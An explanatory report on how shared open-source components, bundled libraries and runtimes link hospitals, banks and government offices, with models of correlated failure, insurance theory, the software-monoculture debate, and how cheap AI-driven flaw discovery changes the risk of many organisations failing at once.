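# Shared software components and correlated failures across sectors when AI finds the flaws

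## What shared software components are and how they can fail together

A software component is a piece of code that one party builds and others reuse in their own products. Some components are open-source, meaning their developers publish the code for anyone to use, and companies sell others. Programmers take ready-made code for jobs such as encrypting a connection or unpacking a compressed file, and write only what is specific to their product. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that banks, hospitals, water companies and government offices that have little else in common run the same code, and one mistake in it can leave all of them open to attack at the same time.

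AI has made such mistakes cheap to find, and many of those it finds are in widely used code. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) describes models working through decades of neglected flaws in the most widely used libraries. A researcher at the security firm Calif, working with AI, took an hour to find a serious flaw in the software that runs Java programs. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) puts the AI cost of finding the flaw and producing the first working attack at under $200. How strong is the link between one shared flaw and failures in many sectors at once, and can anyone measure it with software inventories, rankings of critical components or models from finance?

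### How a program is assembled

Programmers fetch most open-source components from a registry, a public service that hosts packages. A package is a unit of reusable code with a name and a version number. Each language has its own registry: npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, Maven Central for Java, and Packagist for PHP. *What Is Under the Hood?* (Tamanna and Uddin, 2026), a study of flaws in construction software, uses the standard terms for two kinds of dependency. A direct dependency is a package that a project's developers list themselves. A transitive dependency is an unlisted package that another dependency needs. The installation tool fetches both kinds automatically.

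A hypothetical hospital runs a bed-management program from a small vendor, which also lets family doctors upload scanned referral letters through a web page. Instead of writing their own code to handle documents, the vendor's developers used a document package from a registry. They chose only this first layer. The document package uses an image package to turn scans into pages, and the image package uses a small library to unpack compressed image data. Two volunteers wrote that library fifteen years ago and still maintain it at weekends. The hospital's IT manager knows about the bed program and the vendor's developers know about the document package, but probably nobody at either organisation has heard of the unpacking library, which handles every scan that comes in from outside. Through other packages, the same library is also part of a bank's cheque scanner, a water company's mapping software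 and a tax office's upload form.

*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces a real chain much like this one, from the Python package scppin, through a second package, igraph, to libxml2, a library that reads XML files. The copy of libxml2 inside igraph contained a known flaw.

Each package in a dependency chain may also depend on several others. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted dependencies for 50 popular projects in each of ten registries. The average Java project listed 5.4 packages and pulled in another 74.9 through them. The figures were 30.9 and 52.8 for JavaScript, and 12.2 and 12.2 for PHP. One typical Java project listed eight packages and ended up with 127 in total, and GitHub, the code-hosting company, gives an example of a JavaScript project that goes from 21 to 1,000.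 Projects varied very widely around these averages, and 50 popular projects cannot represent a whole language. Still, in all ten registries, the average project pulled in at least as many packages indirectly as its developers had picked.

A registry at least leaves a record of what a project fetched, but many components are bundled instead, meaning that a developer copies someone else's library into a product and ships the two together. The libxml2 in igraph was copied this way from a package for the Red Hat family of Linux systems. Updating a computer's operating system replaces the system's own libxml2 but not igraph's copy. Only about 2% of the 100,000 most popular Python packages bundle libraries like this, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found that 28% of packages receive a bundled library through their dependencies.

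Commercial vendors also build the same component into many products. Tamanna and Uddin cite a notice from the design-software company Autodesk that lists 20 flaws in one component, which the company had built into AutoCAD, Revit, Civil 3D and several other products. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the flaws researchers disclosed in 2019 in VxWorks, an operating system for aircraft and industrial machinery, affected more than 200 million devices across every critical infrastructure sector.

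Bundling also determines who can repair what. Suppose the two volunteers fix their unpacking library. If each package ships its own copy of the one below, the makers of the image package must adopt the new version, then the makers of the document package, then the vendor of the bed program, before the hospital can install the fix. The bank and the tax office each wait on a different chain of people.

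All of these components depend on the runtime, the program that executes code written in a language such as Java or PHP. Developers rarely think of it as a dependency. The files in which Java developers list their packages cover libraries, and Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026), an article on a Java community site, warns that the usual inventory tools barely register the runtime. Java has a reputation for safety because its runtime checks every access to memory. But much of the Java and PHP runtimes is written in lower-level languages that make no such checks, as Calif points out, so a mistake there can undermine programs whose own code is faultless. Vendors also bundle runtimes with their applications. Greig's *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (2026) reports that after Calif's disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told organisations to look for copies of Java inside other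 companies' applications.

### From a flaw to a failed service

Four steps lead from a flaw in the unpacking library to a hospital that cannot assign beds: vulnerability, exposure, exploitation and service failure. People often mistake evidence about one step for proof of the next.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in code that an attacker could use. Publicly known flaws receive a CVE number, an identifier from a shared catalogue. A researcher might discover that a malformed image makes the unpacking library overwrite memory it should leave alone. The mistake may be fifteen years old, and it has not yet affected the hospital.

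Exposure means that an organisation runs the vulnerable component in a way an attacker could reach. Our hospital is exposed because its upload page faces the internet and passes every scan to the library. A second hospital that runs the same program with the upload page switched off may not be. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), a system in which AI agents judge such cases, gives two conditions for exposure. An attacker must control some path from outside the program to the flawed code, and the program must be able to enter the state that triggers the flaw. An old version of the web server nginx meets both conditions because it hands internet traffic to OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed flaw. The database MongoDB ships with a flawed version of Brotli, a compression library, but does not meet both conditions because its default settings never select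 Brotli for network messages. A tool that only compares component versions with CVE records flags both programs.

Most of the alarming percentages in this field measure vulnerability, but readers tend to mistake them for exposure. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025) counts 63% of the latest releases on Maven Central as affected by flaws in transitive dependencies, looking three levels down. Tamanna and Uddin found at least one package version with a known flaw in 80% of the 494 construction projects they managed to scan, out of 904. Neither study checked whether an attacker could reach the flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked whether other packages' code could reach the faulty function for ten flaws in bundled libraries, and found 312 such packages among the 100,000 most popular in Python. Ten flaws are too narrow a sample to give an estimate for Python as a whole, but the result suggests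 that far fewer packages have a usable path to a flaw than match a list of known flaws. Even a usable path inside a package doesn't establish exposure, which also depends on how somebody has installed the finished program. Foojay shows that exposure to Java4Shell, for example, depends partly on the server's processor.

Exploitation is the successful use of a flaw against a system. The best-known record of it is CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that attempts also count as exploitation for the catalogue, even against a decoy machine that defenders have set up as a trap. Scanning, research and demonstration code do not count. An entry therefore proves that someone made a real attempt to exploit the flaw, but it is weaker evidence that any attempt succeeded.

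Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November, about twice the total for all of 2025, with the exploited share steady near 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German AI news site. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a share of about 1% for flaws that AI discovered. The share also varies by package registry. In the data behind *KEVGraph* (2026), a method for deciding which flaws to fix first, 2.37% of flaws in Java packages are known to be exploited, compared with 0.53% in JavaScript and 0.12% in Python.

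It is less clear how fast exploitation is growing. Dontje puts the yearly rise in published flaws at 105% and the rise in known exploited flaws at 37%. VulnCheck's steady share implies that exploited flaws roughly doubled too. The two may rely on different lists. Either way, the number of flaws AI has found is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Although only a small percentage of flaws are exploited, one exploited flaw in a widely used library can do more damage than a thousand in programs that few people use.

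Service failure, the last step, means that the organisation can no longer do its work. Exploitation does not always cause it. An intruder could exploit the flaw to quietly copy patient records while the wards go on assigning beds. Whether service fails depends largely on what the attacker wants, on backups, on whether the staff can manage with paper for a week, and on what managers decide. When ransomware, which locks up data for payment, struck Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company itself shut down the fuel pipelines, as Forscey and colleagues recount. Our hospital could lose its bed program without an attack if the IT manager read about the flaw and shut the program down.

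### Failing together

Failures are correlated when organisations fail together more often than they would if their risks were independent. Suppose the hospital and the bank each have a 1% chance of losing their main systems in a given year. If the two risks are independent, both organisations fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If half of each one's risk instead comes from a single shared flaw that would strike both, the double failure happens about once in 200 years, fifty times as often. Each organisation's own risk is still 1%, so neither would notice the difference by studying only itself.

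In a common-cause failure, one shared flaw or update hits every victim directly. For example, an attacker could send the same malformed image to a hospital, a bank and a tax office that share the flaw. All three could fail even if they have no dealings with one another. In contagion, one victim's failure causes the next one's. If an attacker disables only a laboratory firm, a hospital that depends on it receives no blood results and cancels operations, even though the hospital's own software is sound. Contagion occurred in 2016, when attackers sent a flood of traffic to Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system, and people could no longer reach Twitter or PayPal.

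Common-cause failures and contagion require different remedies. Correcting the library everywhere removes the common cause, while the hospital needs a second laboratory to guard against contagion. They also require different evidence. A list of components can reveal a possible common cause, but tracing contagion takes a record of who supplies whom. Tamanna and Uddin note that two programs may rely on the same package without any failure being able to pass from one to the other.

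Researchers use different terms for these failures. In *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, Welburn and Strong (2021) separate common-cause failures from cascading ones. Forscey and colleagues call a cascade a "chain reaction" and use "contagion" for what Welburn and Strong call common-cause failure, in which identical copies fail at the same time. Some events fit both descriptions. The WannaCry ransomware, which compromised over 230,000 computers within a day in 2017, spread from machine to machine but could infect only those with the same flaw in Windows.

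A shared component can also fail for different reasons. Log4Shell, the flaw in the logging library Log4j that became public in 2021, was an accident that did no harm until people learned to exploit it. The backdoor in the compression library xz, which an engineer noticed in 2024, was sabotage, and whoever planted it did not need to search for it. The CrowdStrike failure of the same year happened when the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines when they loaded it. No attacker was involved, and the service failed at once, without the steps of exposure and exploitation.

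The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* groups the CrowdStrike outage with three attacks, on the grounds that an economist can treat them alike whatever the cause. That grouping is reasonable for adding up losses but too coarse for judging what AI changes, because making flaws easier to find mainly affects accidental ones like Log4Shell. The usual fix for an accidental flaw is to install the newest version quickly, but planted code and faulty updates also arrive in new versions. A hospital that installs every release within an hour therefore closes old flaws soonest but is also among the first to run a bad release.

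## The theory of correlated failure, and what AI changes in it

Security specialists argued about the danger of shared software long before AI could find flaws in it. In September 2003, Geer, Pfleeger and five colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and could fall to the same attack. They compared this to a monoculture, a single crop that one blight can wipe out, and the term came to be used for software too.

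### The monoculture argument

Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversification. A hospital that keeps a spare server has redundancy, which protects it well against random faults, since two hard disks rarely fail on the same day. The spare doesn't protect against a software flaw, because both servers run the same software. For that the hospital needs diversification, meaning a different kind of system. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted governments to make Microsoft offer Office on rival systems, because customers who relied on Office could not easily leave Windows.

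The trade association that published *CyberInsecurity* had already warned against Microsoft during the company's antitrust case, so it was not neutral. But the argument applies to any software with the same reach. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) point out in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* that Windows has since faced stronger competition, while libraries such as OpenSSL and zlib, which compresses data, run on every platform. A bank that switches from Windows to Linux is therefore still part of a monoculture, because it depends on the same libraries.

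### A hundred organisations

If 100 organisations each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year, an average of two fail per year, whether or not they share software. If their failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more fail in the same year is about one in a hundred trillion. If all 100 depend on one component and always fail together, the chance is 2%, because any year with a failure is a year in which all 100 fail.

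The average is the same in both cases, so it cannot reveal the difference. The variance, the usual measure of spread, can. For n organisations that each fail with chance p, the variance of the number of failures is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

where r is the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. In the example the variance is 1.96 when r is 0 and 196 when r is 1. Because the formula multiplies r by n − 1, even a weak correlation matters in a large group. An r of 0.01, which nobody would notice by watching two organisations, doubles the variance. An r of 0.1 makes it about eleven times as large.

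Böhme and colleagues describe an insurer covering 200 firms, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $40 million however correlated the losses are. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be close to that. At a correlation of 0.3, the insurer runs a real risk of paying $100 million, more than twice what it collects if it sets premiums at the expected loss. It can charge more, but at some price firms stop buying and the market disappears.

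### Inside one firm and between firms

Failures can also be correlated among the computers within a single hospital. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, therefore separate correlation inside a firm from correlation between firms. An employee who sabotages the hospital's network may take down most of its machines without affecting any bank, so correlation is high inside the firm and low between firms. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can raise both if it exploits a flaw in Windows.

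*On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) applies this distinction to the insurance market. A firm whose computers fail one at a time has small, predictable losses and can pay for them itself. Insurance becomes worth buying when failures inside the firm are correlated. Correlation between firms raises the premium, because the insurer must hold enough capital to pay many customers in the same year. Sabotage by employees is therefore a good risk to insure, since it can disable many machines in one firm without affecting others. A flaw in a shared component can hit every machine in a firm and every firm on the insurer's books, which gives insurers the most reason to refuse cover even though firms have the most reason to want it.

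The evidence for correlation was mostly anecdotal until Böhme and Kataria examined records from 35 decoy computers around the world. They found that attack activity at different decoys tended to rise together. But decoys only record attempted attacks and provide no service that an attack could disrupt, so the result is good evidence that attacks arrive together and only weak evidence that organisations fail together.

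### When the attack works only at some of them

Systems that share a component do not necessarily fail together. Schneier signed the 2003 warning but came to think the comparison with crops too simple, as he explains in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Two computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. He notes that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%. The variety Schneier describes is real, but Storm spread largely by tricking people into opening email attachments, so the figure is a poor guide to flaws that attackers can exploit without any action by the victim.

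A small model can take account of it. Let s be the chance that a flaw in the shared component becomes usable to attackers in a given year, and q the chance that an attack then succeeds at any one organisation. Suppose that, once the flaw is usable, success at one organisation has no bearing on success at the next. Each organisation then fails with chance s q, and any two both fail with chance s q². Their covariance is s q² − s² q². Dividing it by the variance for one organisation, s q (1 − s q), gives the correlation:

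r = q (1 − s) / (1 − s q)

When s is small, r is roughly q. If every organisation ran the unpacking library but an attack on it worked at only one in ten, the correlation would be about 0.1. Varied configurations can therefore limit correlation even when every organisation uses the same component.

The table keeps each organisation's yearly risk at 2% and varies s and q.

| Chance s that the flaw becomes usable | Chance q of success at each organisation | Correlation r | Chance that 20 or more of 100 fail | Chance that 50 or more fail |
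|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4% | 50% | 0.49 | 4% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.18 | 5.4% | practically zero |
| 20% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.04% | practically zero |

Lower correlation can increase the danger. As q falls from 100% to 20%, a year with 20 failures becomes more likely, because usable flaws appear more often and each still hits enough organisations. The chance drops sharply only when q falls to 10%. How low q needs to be depends on how many failures a country can cope with at once.

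The model understates the risk in some ways. Organisations that copy the same default settings, or hire the same IT contractor, tend to all withstand an attack or all succumb to it, which makes the worst years worse. The model also treats attacks as random. Böhme and colleagues accept this assumption for opportunistic attackers, who try one standard technique on everybody, but less so for attackers who study a victim and keep adjusting until they get in. Forscey and colleagues likewise warn that a patient attacker can make an unlikely chain of events almost certain. The model also leaves out contagion, which requires a model of the links between firms, such as DebtRank from finance.

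### The case for sharing

If the 100 organisations each replaced the shared unpacking library with their own, there would be 100 libraries, each with its own mistakes and hardly anyone looking for them. When they share one library, a researcher who examines it is checking it for all 100 organisations, and one fix protects everyone who installs it.

This could easily outweigh the danger of failing together. Suppose each of 100 organisations has a 5% chance of failing in a year with its own library and only 0.5% with a shared one. The separate libraries cause five failures in an average year, ten times as many as the shared one. But the chance of 20 or more failures in one year is about 1 in 10 million with separate libraries, and 1 in 200 with the shared one if it takes everybody down at once. The IT manager of any single hospital should clearly pick the shared library. A health minister might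 reasonably prefer separate ones, because he or she can cope with five closed hospitals but not with 100.

Diversity also costs money. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a printed exchange about the 2003 warning, Aucsmith points out that many companies write their own applications and would have to develop them for each platform. Airlines standardise their fleets to make them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though a design defect could then ground more of their aircraft. Schneier adds that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two systems set up by people who know less.

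The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop of experts who considered the plan. They distinguished three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes by the people who install and run a system, technology attacks exploit programmers' mistakes, and trust attacks exploit a network designer's misplaced trust in some machine. The experts believed that configuration attacks were the most common and that one carefully built configuration would stop many of them, so they recommended going ahead. But they had no data on how common each kind of attack was, and they warned that a monoculture is especially vulnerable to technology attacks, which include attacks on flaws in shared components.

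When a fix benefits everyone, each beneficiary would prefer that someone else pay for it. Böhme and colleagues find this problem even among insurers, who could reduce their worst losses by helping to remove flaws from common software. Their competitors would benefit just as much, so no insurer has a reason to go first. In the case of our unpacking library, the two volunteers who maintain it at weekends do the work that others benefit from. A hundred organisations rely on them, and perhaps none has ever looked at the code.

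A fix also protects only those who install it. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, the patch that would have stopped it had been available for six months. Geer and colleagues observe that operators of critical infrastructure are often slow to patch, with good reason, because a bad patch could interrupt the service. So the argument that one fix protects everyone is weakest for some of the organisations whose failure would matter most.

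### When diversity helps

Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using operating systems from ten unrelated vendors would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw. But he doubted that anyone could find more than three suitable systems, and called talk of monocultures "accurate but irrelevant".

In the 100-organisation example, adding a few alternative systems makes total collapse much less likely but partial failures more frequent. Assume again that each system has a 2% chance of failing each year, and that every organisation on it fails at once. If half the organisations move to a second system, as a 50% cap would require, the chance that at least 50 fail doubles to 4%, because either system can now cause it, but the chance of losing all 100 drops to 1 in 2,500. With three systems, the chance of 20 or more failures rises to almost 6%, but the chance of 50 or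 more falls to roughly 1 in 850. With ten systems, the chance of 50 or more is below one in a million, but 20 or more still fail together in 1.6% of years, only slightly below the 2% for a single system.

It also matters whether the diversity is within organisations or between them. Machines inside one organisation tend to trust each other, so an attacker who gets into the weakest can often reach the rest. Schneider's workshop concluded that a mixture of systems makes this easier, because it offers more ways in. A hospital that adds a second operating system may well become less safe. If the hospital runs one system and the bank runs another, neither gives attackers an extra way in, and the correlation between their failures falls. This kind of diversity would address the 2003 warning, but no single firm has much reason to pay for it. Böhme and colleagues suggest that insurers could give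 firms a reason by charging less to those whose risks differ from everybody else's.

All of this assumes that different software has different flaws. In N-version programming, teams independently write versions of the same program. The simulations in *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2020) assume that such versions naturally have different bugs. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. Across a million test runs, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain. Separate teams may find the same parts of a problem hard. They may also follow the same written standard, and Schneider's workshop warned that a successful standard is itself a monoculture.

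A cheaper approach keeps the shared program and varies each running copy automatically. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at random addresses in memory, so that an attack written for one layout would usually fail on another. Birman and Schneider (2009) argue in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. In the model, this diversity lowers q while everyone still benefits from one fix. But an attack that misses its address tends to crash the program, which is a good outcome for a bank protecting its customers' data but a much worse one for a hospital that needs its bed program running.

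### What AI may change

AI can make bad years more frequent by increasing the number of usable flaws, which raises s, and can make them much worse by making attacks more reliable, which raises q. With s at 10% and q at 20%, there are two failures in an average year. If AI doubles s, the average rises to four and the chance of 20 or more failures doubles to about 11%. If it doubles q instead, the average is also four and the chance of 20 or more is about 10%, but the chance of 40 or more is above 5%, compared with less than one in a million when s doubles.

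Finding more flaws raises s if attackers can use them before anyone repairs them, but a higher s lowers the correlation. If s rises from 10% to 50% and q stays at 20%, r drops from 0.18 to 0.11 because failures have become more common at every organisation. The chance of 20 or more failures meanwhile rises to 27%, so anyone tracking only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

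When an attack comes sooner after a flaw is discovered, q is higher because fewer organisations have installed the fix. Suppose that every 30 days half of the organisations still without the fix install it, and that the attack works at 40% of the organisations without it. Sixty days after the fix is released, a quarter of organisations still lack it, so q is 10%. After one day nearly all of them lack it, and q is about 39%. If s is 10%, attacking after one day instead of 60 raises the chance of 20 or more failures from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10.

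AI may also raise q by adapting the attack to each target. A human attacker who has to rework an attack for every processor, firewall and setting will give up on most victims. If an AI agent can rework it for a few dollars, the varied configurations that Schneier relied on protect far fewer organisations. This change would weaken his reply more than any other possible change, because it depends on adaptation being expensive.

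AI also weakens the case for diverse software. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker always succeeds against a neighbouring machine if they know a flaw in the version it runs, and only some of the time if they don't. If AI can find a flaw in every version, the attacker always succeeds and diversity gives no protection. Attackers were already combining flaws in 2001, when the Nimda worm used five separate ones to spread. Using rare software also protects less when a working attack costs a few hundred dollars, because the attacker no longer needs thousands of victims to make it worthwhile. Organisations with no component in common could then fail together because one attacker knew flaws in all their systems.

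Rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same flaw, also becomes more likely when attackers and defenders can run similar models over the same public code. Someone else is then more likely to report a flaw that an attacker is keeping secret. But if a maintainer needs three months to repair a flaw, an attacker is also more likely to find it before the repair is ready. So rediscovery should lower s where repairs are quick and raise it where they are slow.

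Maintainers can use the same tools to search their code before they release it, and every flaw they remove that way lowers s for all users at once. Sharing a component is an advantage here, because one good search of the unpacking library protects the hospital, the bank and the tax office, whereas 100 private libraries need 100 searches and 100 people willing to act on the results. For flaws in versions already in use, an early fix also lowers q, but only as fast as organisations install it. Even if the volunteers repaired their library in an afternoon, the hospital would still have to wait for everyone in between to pass the fix on. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new code to see what the volunteers changed.

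## Measurements of who depends on what

The danger from a flaw in our unpacking library depends first on how many organisations run it, but no public register lists the components in hospitals' and banks' software. Researchers have therefore mapped the package registries, which record dependencies. In such a map, each package is a point with a line to every package it needs. Following the lines backwards from the unpacking library leads to every package that a flaw in it could affect.

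### JavaScript in 2018

In *Small World with High Risks* (2019), Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues mapped the dependencies between packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, using records up to April 2018, when it held 676,539 packages. Their main measure is a package's reach, the number of other packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, or 20% to 25% of the registry.

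The average npm package listed 2.8 dependencies in 2018, up from 1.3 in 2011, but pulled in about 80 when indirect dependencies are included. Zimmermann and colleagues put the average number of packages that depend on a given package, directly or indirectly, at about 230. As they point out, these two averages should be equal, because each time one package depends on another, it adds one to both totals. They may have averaged over different sets of packages. With either figure, a flaw in a package picked at random would affect 0.03% of npm or less on average, compared with a quarter for a flaw in the most influential package. People who look for flaws don't pick packages at random, so the average is a poor guide to what they will find.

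In 2018, an attacker persuaded the maintainer of the package event-stream to share the right to publish new versions. Event-stream had a reach of 5,466, and attackers could have targeted another 1,165 packages with at least that reach.

Control over npm was even more concentrated among people, with just 20 maintainers having packages that together reached more than half of the registry. This matters most for sabotage, because an attacker who steals one maintainer's password can plant code in all of that person's packages. It also affects repairs. If our two volunteers also looked after a second library and then gave up, both libraries would go unrepaired, even though neither depends on the other. *Modeling interconnected social and technical risks in open source software ecosystems* (Schueller and Wachs, 2024) measures risk in the Rust language from shared maintainers as well as from dependencies.

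Reach probably overstates how many packages a single flaw could affect. Zimmermann and colleagues recorded dependencies between package names, not versions, so a package that accepts only version 2 of a library counts towards the library's reach even when the flaw is in version 3. The data also predate npm's growth to more than 2 million packages.

*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) provides a newer map of Python dependencies and examines how a decline in the maintenance of one package affects those that depend on it. According to *showing our work* (2026), a blog post about the study, the model covers 718,750 packages and two million dependencies. That is again about 2.8 dependencies per package.

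### How far a flaw could spread

*A Strategic Model of Software Dependency Networks* (Fritz, Georg and colleagues, 2024) maps 696,790 dependencies among 35,473 Rust repositories, the online folders in which developers keep a project's code. It adapts models of infectious disease to count how many packages a flaw would affect as it passes from one package to those that depend on it. A flaw in the most influential repository could affect almost 90% of the others within two steps.

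That is far above the 25% for npm. Part of the difference probably comes from the samples, since the Rust repositories average almost 20 dependencies each. Fritz and colleagues call the process contagion, but the comparison with disease is imperfect. No package has to fail before the next one is at risk, so the risk has a common cause.

In a later version of the work, *Vulnerability Webs*, Fritz and colleagues studied 52,897 dependencies among 16,102 Python repositories. They again modelled the spread of flaws as an epidemic and concluded that AI-assisted coding lowers the risk. An AI tool can write a small function that a developer would otherwise have imported, which removes a dependency. But the new code may contain mistakes, as in the earlier example of 100 private libraries, and counting dependencies will not reveal them.

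Dependency loops spread flaws further. If package A needs B, B needs C and C needs A, a flaw in any of them affects all three, along with everything that depends on them. Network researchers call such a group strongly connected. In *Vulnerability of Package Dependency Networks*, Setó-Rey, Santos-Martín and López-Nozal calculated the expected damage from random defects in simplified versions of the Python, Java and JavaScript registries. One giant strongly connected group accounted for most of that damage.

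*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) used an August 2024 snapshot of Maven Central, the Java registry. The study started from the 5,000 most used libraries and followed links outwards for two steps, which produced a map of about 1.4 million libraries and individual releases. The largest strongly connected group held 208,270 of them, or 15%. Because the map links each library to its past releases, some of the loops in this group may run through versions that nobody uses together any more.

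Ogenrwot and colleagues give more prominence to another number, the 99.81% of the sample that belongs to one connected network. This figure reveals little about how flaws spread, because it ignores the direction of the dependencies. Two libraries count as connected if they merely share a dependency, even though a flaw in one could never affect the other. A sample that grows outwards from the most popular libraries is also bound to be well connected.

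The most central packages are not always the most dangerous. Several of the packages that Ogenrwot and colleagues rank highest, such as JUnit and Hamcrest, are tools for testing code. Developers run them while building a program and normally leave them out of the finished product, so a flaw in JUnit threatens developers' computers much more than a hospital's.

Ogenrwot and colleagues warn of cascading failures if central libraries fail, but they did not test this by removing any from the network. Other studies come closer to such a test by estimating the effect of protecting some components. In the Rust network, protecting the ten most important repositories reduced the spread of flaws by nearly 40%. Setó-Rey and colleagues also found that protecting a small fraction of packages helps a great deal. For npm, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that checking every new release of the top 300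 packages would halve the number of unchecked packages behind an average installation, and that checking those of the top 1,500 would cut it to a tenth.

In these calculations protection always works, but in practice someone has to read the code. One new release of each of the top 400 npm packages came to more than 100,000 changed lines. That amount of reading was a strong objection in 2019, but it is a weaker one now that AI models can do much of the work.

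### One industry

Tamanna and Uddin's study of construction software shows how much projects within a single industry can share components. They collected 904 public projects from GitHub, including programs that schedule building work, check digital models of buildings or spot missing hard hats in site photographs. Their scanner needed a file that lists a project's dependencies, and 375 projects had none that it could read. Another 35 gave no usable result, which left 494 projects, or 55% of those collected.

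The scanner found a known flaw in 395 projects, or 80% of those it could read. If it was right about those projects, the share for all 904 could be between 44% and 89%. The share was higher, at 96%, among the 263 projects with better records in the form of a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, including transitive ones. These projects also differed in other ways, such as the languages they used. The most common weakness, found in 86% of the affected projects, was a failure to limit how much memory or other resources a program can use. An attacker can exploit this to stop a service without breaking into it.

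Tamanna and Uddin then worked out how few packages account for most of the affected projects. They started with the flawed package that appeared in the most projects, then repeatedly added the one that appeared in the most projects not yet counted.

| Package | What it handles | Affected projects that use it | Projects newly reached | Share reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postcss | web page styles | 183 | 183 | 46.3% |
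| idna | internet domain names | 110 | 90 | 69.1% |
| qs | web address queries | 116 | 21 | 74.4% |
| pillow | images | 101 | 20 | 79.5% |
| jackson-databind | data in JSON format | 18 | 12 | 82.5% |
| brace-expansion | text patterns | 173 | 10 | 85.1% |

Ten packages reached 90.4% of the affected projects, and none of the ten has anything to do with construction.

A single flaw would probably affect a smaller share of the industry than these percentages suggest. Postcss is a JavaScript package and idna a Python one, so reaching 69% would take at least two separate flaws. Even 46% is probably too high for a single flaw, because a project counts if its version of postcss has any known flaw, and different versions can have different ones. The 46% is also a share of only the affected projects, while 37% of all the projects scanned had a flawed version of postcss. Many of those may use it only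 while building their web pages.

It is also unclear who runs these programs. Individuals owned 412 of the 494 scanned projects, and more than half had no stars, GitHub's version of a "like". Tamanna and Uddin did not check whether any construction company used them. The study is good evidence of what developers of construction software depend on, but weaker evidence of what builders have on their computers.

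Still, they argue plausibly that because construction firms work together on one building and then separate, a flaw could expose many of them at once with nobody still responsible for updating the tools they shared.

### Software in use

Audits of commercial products come closer to what companies run. *Agentic Dependency Transformations* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the software company Synopsys, which found open-source code in 96% of the commercial codebases it audited and estimated that 77% of their code was open-source. Tamanna and Uddin cite an audit of 965 codebases that found flaws in open-source code in 86% of them. Correlated failure requires everyone to use the same code, and these figures show only that almost everyone uses some open-source code.

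A census by the Linux Foundation and Harvard University pools security firms' scans of the software their customers run in production and ranks the packages that appear most often. The rankings combine all customers, so they don't show whether the banks among them use the same packages as the hospitals.

Nobody seems to have published a count like Tamanna and Uddin's for health, energy, finance or government. Even armed forces may not know what is in their software. SWP's *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces*, a German study of military software supply chains, recommends that policymakers require suppliers to tell the German armed forces which components their products contain.

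For *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?*, Ottonello and Rizzo (2024) built a database that links flaws in software companies' products, and related attacks, to those companies' customers. Customers exposed to a flaw were more likely to suffer a cyberattack, invested less, and had slower sales growth. This is much better evidence of harm to businesses than any map of a software registry can give. But a database that links vendors to customers would miss many shared components. If a hospital and a bank bought from different vendors, it would show no connection between them, even if both vendors had built in the same unpacking library.

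### What the maps leave out

The most serious gap may be software written in C and C++, which includes OpenSSL, zlib and much of the Java and PHP runtimes. These languages have no central registry comparable to npm, so researchers have no ready-made record of dependencies to map. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) covers 31,267 reports of flaws in open-source packages and notes that none of the earlier studies it reviewed had covered C or C++ packages. Its own 1,719 reports for the two languages all came from one security firm, Snyk, and none from GitHub's public database.

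Maps of package registries also omit runtimes and bundled copies of software. A map of the Python registry, for example, would show that scppin depends on igraph, but not that igraph contains a copy of libxml2.

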